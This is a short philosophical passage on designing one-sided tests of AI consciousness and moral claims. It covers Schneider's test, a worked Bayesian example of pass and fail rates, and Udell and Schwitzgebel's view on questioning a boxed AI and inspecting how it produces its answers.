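Schneider's test is meant to be informative only when an AI passes, because infants, who may well be conscious, would fail it. A moral test could also be one-sided without breaking the rule about failures, but only if agents rarely passed. Suppose agents had a 9% chance of passing if a moral claim were true and a 1% chance if it were false. A pass would raise 50% confidence in the claim to 90%, while a failure would lower it only to about 48%. Such a test would be very useful, but its users would need a reason to think that agents were nine times as likely to pass if the claim was true.

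Udell and Schwitzgebel still see considerable value in boxing an AI and asking it questions, particularly if researchers also examine how it produces its answers. If researchers found that an agent shares food because of an internal signal for its neighbour's hunger, this would impress people who already believe that other people's hunger is a reason to feed them, but it wouldn't give people who deny this a reason to change their minds.
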